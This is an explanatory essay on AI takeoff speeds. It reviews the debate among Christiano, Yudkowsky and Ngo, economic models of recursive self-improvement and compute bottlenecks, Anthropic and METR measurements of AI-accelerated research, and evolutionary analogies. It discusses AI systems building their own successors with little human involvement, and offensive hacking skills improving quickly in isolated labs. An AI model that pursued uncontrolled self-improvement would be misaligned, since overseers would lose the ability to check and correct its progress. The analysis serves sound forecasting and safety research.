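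Ngo is very uncertain, but his best guess is that compute and insight used to be substitutes, because AI programs relied on knowledge of particular subjects. He thinks they may now be complements, because researchers look for general methods that make use of more compute. Christiano said in 2021 that new ideas in deep learning increasingly "trade off against modest improvements in model size", which sounds like the middle row with a multiple well below ten. Researchers could test this by training old and new methods at several scales.

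A late discovery also requires that nobody found the idea sooner. Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He adds that researchers don't understand in detail why their networks work, so they could easily miss something important. He gave only a 30% chance that developers continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems.

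### Training on what is easy to measure

In his other argument, Ngo accepts Christiano's rule that only the quantities people optimise tend to improve gradually, but uses it to challenge Christiano's conclusion that AI's usefulness will improve gradually. Developers may want useful AI, but training optimises for whatever score they give it, and they may not know how to score the abilities they care about most. For example, good feedback on a year of scientific work is slow and expensive to get, and a realistic place to practise such work is hard to build. Ngo calls this mismatch *capabilities misspecification*. He finds it plausible that developers will train AI on the most easily measured tasks that seem to require high intelligence, and hope that the skills carry over to everything else. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which it trained to predict the next word of a text.

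If so, the ability that matters most is a by-product of training, as the ability to do mathematics was a by-product of natural selection. By Christiano's own rule, by-products can change quickly. The score that developers are working to raise could go up a little every month while the ability they hope for stays flat for years and then jumps.

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software. The model can learn to fix 60% of the bugs by recognising familiar mistakes. To fix the rest, it has to guess the cause, test the guess and try again. As its score rises from 40% to 60%, it learns to recognise more mistakes, but its ability to investigate an unfamiliar problem barely changes. As the score rises from 60% to 70%, it learns a general method of investigation that also works on problems in chemistry. The developer sees the software repair score rise steadily, while a chemist who tries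 each new version finds several useless ones and then a very good one.

Christiano grants that a single training run often works this way, but says the field as a whole does not. He argues that if the model could be worth a lot to chemists, some developer will start to test it on chemistry and train it for that. Skill at chemistry is then a target rather than a by-product, so later progress should be gradual. Ngo accepts that this has been true so far, but compares the problem to the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. That difficulty had also appeared only in isolated cases, but many researchers expected it to get worse as systems generalise more widely.

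Ngo also acknowledges that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas people can fill the gaps in what an AI can do. This makes it more likely that AI's economic usefulness will rise gradually even when developers overlook something big. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities that matter without a human partner, such as concealment or fully independent research.

The argument is strongest for abilities that are hard to measure and that nobody is paying for yet. It assumes that a gap will remain between what developers measure and what they want until the ability arrives, but not that intelligence has a hidden core or that one developer has found a secret the rest of the industry missed. Christiano thinks the prospect of profit will usually close the gap before then.

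### What the arguments predict in advance

Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky's view fits any history. Yudkowsky said in the debate that he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark results, machine translation, industrial robots, or which company would be first to achieve something, and to let Yudkowsky choose the question. Yudkowsky answered that, on his view, the future is mostly hard to predict, with rare exceptions.

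Even that can be tested over many events, because someone who expects more surprises should give them higher probabilities. Suppose a gradualist gives each of ten unrelated surprises a 5% chance and a critic gives each of them 20%. If none of the ten happens, the result favours the gradualist by nearly 6 to 1. If one happens, the result favours neither by much, and if two happen, it favours the critic by about 4 to 1. We therefore can't learn much from AlphaGo unless we also count the surprises that didn't happen.

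In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky at first thought the result, if real, refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because EfficientZero improved on MuZero, which DeepMind had put a lot of work into. The writer Gwern estimated that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano replied that the field had probably improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain wasn't very surprising. He added that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play, and that few people had been trying to beat it.

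Yudkowsky said that the approach that leads to powerful AI might also come from a part of the field that few people work on. Christiano expects any such approach to have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. He said he would be really surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial for getting robots to work. Yudkowsky found this frustrating, because whenever he proposed a test, Christiano seemed to say that the present was too unlike the conditions his forecast assumed. Yudkowsky has a point, but Christiano did at least name a result that would count against his own view.

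Yudkowsky's own arguments lead to weaker predictions. Products might go suddenly from no value to great value if precursors often have little effect, but he thinks regulation will keep many of them off the market. If there is a core of general intelligence, he expects little time between its discovery and the end of the world. He said the decisive system might not do much better on existing tasks at first. He suggested that in some scenarios Christiano might be able to declare him right six months before the end.

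Ngo's arguments are easier to check in advance. If compute and insight complement each other in the way that produces larger jumps, the advantage of new training methods should grow as compute increases. If capabilities misspecification is common, abilities that developers don't train for should improve in bigger steps than abilities they do train for. Someone could test the second prediction by comparing progress on a secret set of tasks with progress on published benchmarks.

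### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give different probabilities for one event, an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad. Christiano first put it below 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, as he recalled in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the question. In some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and some kinds of problem are much easier for machines than for people. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and didn't refine his estimate.

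Christiano later specified that the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems that year and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and had three former medallists grade each proof. If its account is accurate, the event happened. The model failed on the problem that Epoch AI calls "brutal", which is consistent with Christiano's low forecast for the hardest problem.

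Before the result was known, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that if Yudkowsky won, people who use both men's forecasts should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, because Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and he had given it 8%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative weight would have risen by a factor of only 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). Someone who was 80% confident in Christiano's view and 20% in Yudkowsky's would therefore now be about 67% confident in Christiano's. Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much at all.

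Both sides can find support in the progress towards the medal. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in 2024. Christiano had thought a bronze or silver medal more likely than gold, and had given the two together perhaps a 20% chance. A gradualist can point to silver one year and gold the next. Someone who agrees with Soares can point out that AlphaProof was a specialised system, while OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, so a new kind of system overtook the old one within a year.

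## The case that automated AI research will speed up progress

Yudkowsky and Ngo expect some step in AI development to be much bigger than earlier ones. Other researchers think takeoff could be very fast without any such step. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and progress can accelerate smoothly until several years' worth happens in a few months. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

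Economists have since tried to work out when that conclusion follows. Even if machines can design better machines, each improvement might be harder than the last, or testing new designs might have to wait for more chips. In 2017 Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived conditions under which automation would make economic growth accelerate. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who predicts a takeoff of about three years, built one of the first formal models of the process for AI.

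In Davidson's model, capability rises steadily with *effective compute*, the computing power used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that an AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20% of it. Closing that gap would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. Davidson thinks growth of more than fivefold is likely and a hundredfold is possible, partly because AI would already be doing some of the research. In his simulations, AI's help shortens the transition by a factor of about 2.5. The transition is still continuous, since slightly more effective compute always gives a slightly more capable system.

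### When the loop sustains itself

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, measures this with elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For example, if output grows with the square root of an input, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the input raises output by about 41%.

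In this model, researchers improve *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers can now match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 1/700 of the training time, so by this simple measure algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

If efficiency is 100 and researchers add 50 in a year, it grows by 50%. When efficiency reaches 200, they have to add 100 a year to keep growth at 50%. Growth speeds up only if the yearly addition more than doubles when efficiency doubles, meaning the addition's elasticity with respect to efficiency is above 1. This elasticity is the exponent r in Ord's growth equation.

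In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, that elasticity is well below 1 when the number of researchers stays fixed. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same pattern. People find the easy improvements early, so an industry has to keep adding researchers to maintain its rate of progress.

AI adds another route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because a gain passes through each of them in turn. Let a be the direct effect of efficiency on the yearly improvement, b the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and c the effect of capability on the yearly improvement. Progress then speeds up without any growth in outside inputs if

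a + b × c > 1

With invented values of 0.3 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total a + bc is 0.7. When efficiency doubles from 100 to 200, the yearly addition rises from 50 to 81, so growth falls from 50% to about 41%. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and c rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1. The same doubling in efficiency then raises the yearly addition from 50 to 107, and growth rises from 50% to about 54%.

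If c is high enough, progress can accelerate while people still do some of the research. Progress can also slow down after AI has taken over all of it, if the difficulty of finding improvements rises quickly enough. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong.

More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for the chips and data used to build still more capable AI. AI companies already benefit from these feedback loops, but building data centres takes longer than changing code, so the paper's calculations focus on the loop in which AI improves algorithms.

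### Why fast progress is not proof

A developer that doubles its budget will make faster progress whether or not its AI contributes anything. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the effect of AI from the effect of spending with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement in AI produces, divided by the extra difficulty of making the next improvement. Only ideas that get through testing and into the next model count towards it. If slow human review keeps half of an AI's useful suggestions out of the next model, the number is half what it would otherwise be.

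When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips or staff speed everything up without changing the number, so the slope of a benchmark chart can't show whether progress sustains itself. The change from below 1 to above 1 is also gradual, so a self-amplifying process may at first look like an ordinary year of good progress.

The time it takes to build each new model also limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and gains take six months to reach a new model, their effect takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips the developer has. With a one-year cycle, it takes at least twenty months. Burtsev also expects the reproduction number to fall as an approach to AI nears its limits, so rapid amplification could stop until somebody finds a better approach.

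Rival developers can strengthen the loop by learning from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the two together is 1.1. Christiano expects competition to make progress smooth, and if Burtsev is right, it could also help progress accelerate.

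### Narrow and broad capabilities

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single quantity, but the skills that improve an algorithm may be of little use in running a hospital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities drive the feedback loop, so scores on AI research tasks could accelerate while AI's general usefulness grows at the same rate as before or more slowly.

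Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if better algorithms continue to improve them. In the example where the total elasticity is 1.1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow about 7% faster. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities falls by 13% with each doubling, because developers run short of data about ordinary work, broad capabilities grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling, even though the algorithms are improving faster.

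A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. The paper suggests that AI might settle old problems in mathematics and find new materials through computational chemistry, while making slow progress in messier fields. World output might hardly change, in which case Christiano's test of takeoff speed would not detect the acceleration.

The separation may not last, however. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn a new job from a few examples during use. Broad capabilities would then catch up quickly. Someone watching only the economy would see a jump, even though narrow capabilities had been accelerating for some time.

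### Growth spurts

AI will also help with some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes, which each cost 50 units of compute. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of these processes and A is overall efficiency, the costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

The table shows what happens if AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of process 2 but can't improve process 1.

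| Times process 2 has doubled in efficiency | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Overall gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |

However good AI becomes at process 2, the total cost can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve process 1 too. The paper calls this a *growth spurt*. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to a natural limit. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast.

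The authors expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. This is consistent with a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence about AI research in general.

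### A rough calibration

The paper also estimates whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. For this it writes the condition as a product:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast developers increase their effort. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at leading developers and the compute they use for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, progress slows unless research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles.

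The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. Across past models, the elasticity of capability to training compute is about 6.5, which means that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. The authors assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

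The estimate of how much each index point adds to productivity starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

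These inputs are so weak that correcting them could reverse the result. The figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024 and covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates for all of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The fourfold gain is engineers' own estimate of their improvement, and the authors think it is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

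| Inputs | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The engineers who reported the fourfold gain were also using Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model the 16 points come from. Their work is only part of research, so even a true fourfold gain for them would raise total research effort by less than fourfold.

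An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, each of those last eight would have added more than 17%, enough to pass the threshold. The authors think the gain per point is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

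### Chips as the limit

If AI takes over more of the thinking in AI research, experiments may become the scarce input. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. A million automated researchers would still have to share those 100 experiments. They might choose better experiments, or learn as much from much smaller ones, in which case extra thinking can replace compute. If it can't, the supply of chips will soon limit progress.

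Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that better software alone can produce an explosion if thinking can readily replace compute and the returns to research are high enough. If thinking can't readily replace compute, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

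Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies shifted their spending strongly towards compute, then compute and labour are probably good substitutes. This is measured by the *elasticity of substitution*, and a value above 1 means the two are substitutes. They estimated it at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

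As the best models grow, experiments near their scale take more compute, so researchers may need a certain number of large experiments rather than a certain amount of compute. When they changed the model to assume this, their estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

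The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is especially sensitive to this ratio because it treats the number of large experiments as constant over time. They also assume that AI won't become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If it does, the limit would be looser than they estimate.

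Compute may matter for another reason. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

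Most of the rest seems to come from ideas that save more compute as models grow. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. The other important change was a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. In an extrapolation to 2023 compute levels, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

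Ngo's argument for discontinuity requires ideas like this, whose value rises with the available compute. However, most of the improvements since 2017 that they tested saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so the figures for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

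If future algorithms follow the same pattern, better software will bring much smaller gains when the supply of chips stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues, however, that developers may have found ideas suited to huge training runs because those were the runs they were planning. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for ideas that work in smaller runs, though nobody knows how many of these exist.

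### More tasks or more copies

The models above add up all research effort into one quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into tasks that can't easily replace one another. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of these tasks it can do, and in *efficiency*, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

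An explosion in AI progress requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI can do more work with the same compute, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

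He derives the return for capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He then removes the part of this progress that came from more compute, which gives a return of 3.45.

The return for efficiency is only 1.07. By his central estimate, AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of compute each year, while research staff grow 2.4-fold. If the return were about 6% lower, it would fall to 1 and rule out an explosion in his model.

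Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also the input with the most conflicting evidence. If he used only the part of algorithmic progress that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, doesn't depend on scale, the return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1.

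This calculation and the 9% estimate concern different periods, so they don't conflict, even though this one seems more favourable to an explosion. The 9% describes how much AI has helped research so far, while Tadepalli's returns describe what would eventually happen if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have in the past. AI's help can be too weak to cause an explosion now but become strong enough once AI does most of the tasks.

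Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, the limit that Whitfill and Wu worry about. He also assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and supports this with the constant failure rate that Ord has since withdrawn. He counts an AI with better research judgment than any person only as a gain in efficiency, so he may underestimate what such an AI could do.

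### The Goodhart singularity

A developer could pass all of these tests and still not get an AI that is good at most things. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that people and AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have no material for practising most jobs. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

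He doesn't think better learning algorithms would solve the problem, because a model can't learn from records that don't exist. He also doesn't think developers can simulate the missing experience. They would need to know what millions of customers want to build a realistic simulation of a market, and customers often reveal this only when somebody offers them a product. Automated researchers in an isolated data centre would therefore improve their AI against tests that stand in for real jobs. By Goodhart's law, its scores would rise towards superintelligent levels while its ability outside the laboratory lagged far behind.

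A defender of the intelligence explosion might say that AI needn't master every job in advance, since it could invent a general method of learning and use it to learn each job as needed. Reed answers that researchers also need varied, real problems to tell which learning methods are better. He expects broad abilities to come from slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

If Reed is right, narrow capabilities can accelerate before AI companies collect the missing data, but broad ones can't. His argument does little to weaken the case for the loop. A laboratory can measure directly whether a change makes training cheaper, so AI research is one of the jobs an AI can practise without customers. Breaking into computers is another, because a developer can fill a data centre with target machines. Some dangerous abilities could therefore improve rapidly even in an isolated laboratory.

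He is also less convincing when he argues that skills carry over little from one task to another. He infers this partly from developers still building practice tasks one at a time, which they might do simply because it is profitable. But those who expect a quick general superintelligence bear the burden of showing that training on programming and mathematics produces good judgment in fields where nobody can easily check the answer.

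### What developers have measured

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states, "We are not there yet," but reports that AI's contribution is growing. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers about what to do next in AI research 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

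In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI has taken over. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Claude led about a quarter of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, staff divided the company's research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

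The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the tasks that Claude leads. Anthropic looked at speed separately and found no sustained twofold acceleration.

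METR published a higher outside estimate on 5 November 2026. From August to October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), they concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, so its estimate doesn't clearly contradict the company's.

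METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI use in research, though the estimate was very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, as the website Globaia reports. The gain came mainly from AI that assists researchers. AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

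This is the best evidence so far that AI is making AI progress faster, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more staff and chips. METR's comparison also covers well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look faster. Some employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which is much higher than the speedup METR found in the company's progress.

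Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

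## What evolution and past technologies show about sudden jumps

METR's figures for Anthropic cover about a year, which is too short to show whether a much larger step is coming. People who argue about such a step often cite two longer records, the evolution of human intelligence and the history of technology. Both can be used to test Christiano's rule that a quantity tends to rise gradually while somebody is optimising it, but may otherwise jump. If he is right, the human leap past other apes is weak evidence about AI, and the large jumps in technology should mostly be in things that few people were trying to improve.

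### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Humans became far more capable than any other animal within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees. This was very fast compared with earlier evolution, and Yudkowsky takes it as evidence that AI could make a similar leap. Christiano replies that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or culture, because these skills had little to do with how a chimpanzee survived and reproduced. A simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at them, but selection would not have strongly favoured it. Ngo calls this the *changing selection pressures* argument.

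The skills that selection favours can also shift. For example, a species' fitness might rise by one unit every thousand generations. For the first 90,000 generations, the gains come from sharper senses and stronger limbs. The species then starts to live in larger groups, where learning from others adds most to fitness, and all the gains of the next 10,000 generations come from getting better at it. Fitness would have risen at a constant rate throughout, but skill at learning from others would have stayed flat for 90% of the time and then risen rapidly.

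Selection always favours fitness, and culture turned out to be extremely good for human fitness, but Christiano gives two reasons why this didn't make culture appear sooner. Selection doesn't favour a skill that benefits only distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, will be selecting for usefulness all along.

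### Why other animals have so little culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo assessed Christiano's argument by estimating two probabilities. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. If the argument requires both to be true, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of holding. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because he considered the whole discussion speculative and thought it covered a small part of what matters.

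The question about chimpanzees is also harder to state precisely than it looks. Some simple changes must exist, since humans did evolve. Ngo later explained that he meant changes that selection for culture could produce fairly quickly, perhaps in 100,000 years, in a species that hadn't first acquired a bigger brain or better social skills.

Ngo distinguishes general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees have fairly good cognitive and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. No non-human animal seems to have even a primitive language, although parrots can form words. Ngo considers three explanations and gives each a very rough probability of being the main one.

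| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful to a species without nearly human cognitive and social skills | 40% | Usefulness itself could rise abruptly |
| Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't favour it directly | 45% | Christiano is right, and the human leap is a poor guide to AI |
| Cultural skills are too complex for a species without nearly human cognitive and social skills | 15% | A system could gain important skills quickly once it has the skills they depend on |

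Slow improvements in memory and attention could make culture valuable quite abruptly. Suppose each animal learns a skill from another and copies it correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of animals that ever have the skill, including its inventor, is then 1/(1 − p). That is ten animals if p is 90% and twenty if p is 95%, so a gain of five percentage points doubles the expected life of an invention. A further gain of 2.5 points doubles it again. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland which suggests that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying.

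A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so as copying improved, a group might gradually retain more skills, one at a time. Ngo agreed his example was not conclusive, but thought copying accuracy probably matters more when skills build on each other. For example, if a craft has twenty steps, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% roughly triples a learner's chance of mastering the whole craft.

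Selection might not favour culture directly because language needs both a speaker and a listener, speakers can lie, and listeners may not return the favour. But animals evolved some other kinds of altruism despite the same problems, often by helping relatives first. Ngo finds it hard to see why chimpanzees would evolve altruism but not simple culture, if culture would have helped them even more. He still thinks the most likely explanation is that selection didn't favour culture directly, because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees for a few thousand years and getting useful cultural skills.

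Ngo later suggested a thought experiment that gets closer to the disagreement. If people bred monkeys by always choosing the ones that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation, would the monkeys advance much more gradually than our ancestors did? Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they wouldn't. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought they would, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

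### Different targets or poor optimisation

Ngo treats evolution as an optimiser that overlooked something, and asks whether AI developers will overlook things too. He suspects they will. He doubts that we would have predicted how much cultural learning could help chimpanzees if we had never seen an example of it.

Shah thinks this misses Christiano's point, which is about what is being optimised, not how well. Evolution selects for animals that leave more offspring, and a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours may not leave more. Shah would expect gradual progress even if AI developers were as bad at optimising as evolution, as long as they judged their systems by usefulness.

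Shah compares evolution to a physics student who needs abstract algebra for research on general relativity. After years of physics, the student learns algebra much faster than a beginner would, so their algebra would improve suddenly without a matching jump in their physics. It would be odd to say that the student had overlooked algebra for years, because they were trying to learn physics. Shah also doubts that poor optimisers produce more jumps, since better understanding can lead to more fundamental discoveries. He thinks nuclear weapons are an example.

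Ngo replied that saying evolution wasn't optimising for culture is roughly equivalent to saying it was optimising badly for fitness. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about AI, though. If evolution failed because it lacked foresight, cleverer optimisers should avoid the problem, but if it had the wrong target, the outcome depends on what developers reward. Shah's reading is closer to what Christiano wrote, but it makes Christiano's argument depend on developers rewarding usefulness, which Ngo's idea of capabilities misspecification calls into question.

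*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* challenges the rule itself. Possible designs of a mind can be pictured as points on a landscape, where higher ground means greater intelligence. Gradient descent and natural selection both move across it in small steps. A process that aims for intelligence follows the steepest way up, so it is more likely than a process that moves for other reasons to reach a cliff, where a small step brings a large gain in intelligence. Direct optimisation could therefore make sudden gains more common. The essay treats the human leap as weak evidence that such cliffs exist, since evolution changed our ancestors only a little in each generation.

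This objection is fair, since optimising a quantity doesn't guarantee that it will rise smoothly. But optimising does affect when sudden gains come. Developers who have always looked for the fastest improvements should find many of the sudden gains while their systems are still weak, when such gains make little difference to the world. They could still be surprised by a sudden gain that is possible only once systems are already highly capable.

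### What the leap says about possible minds

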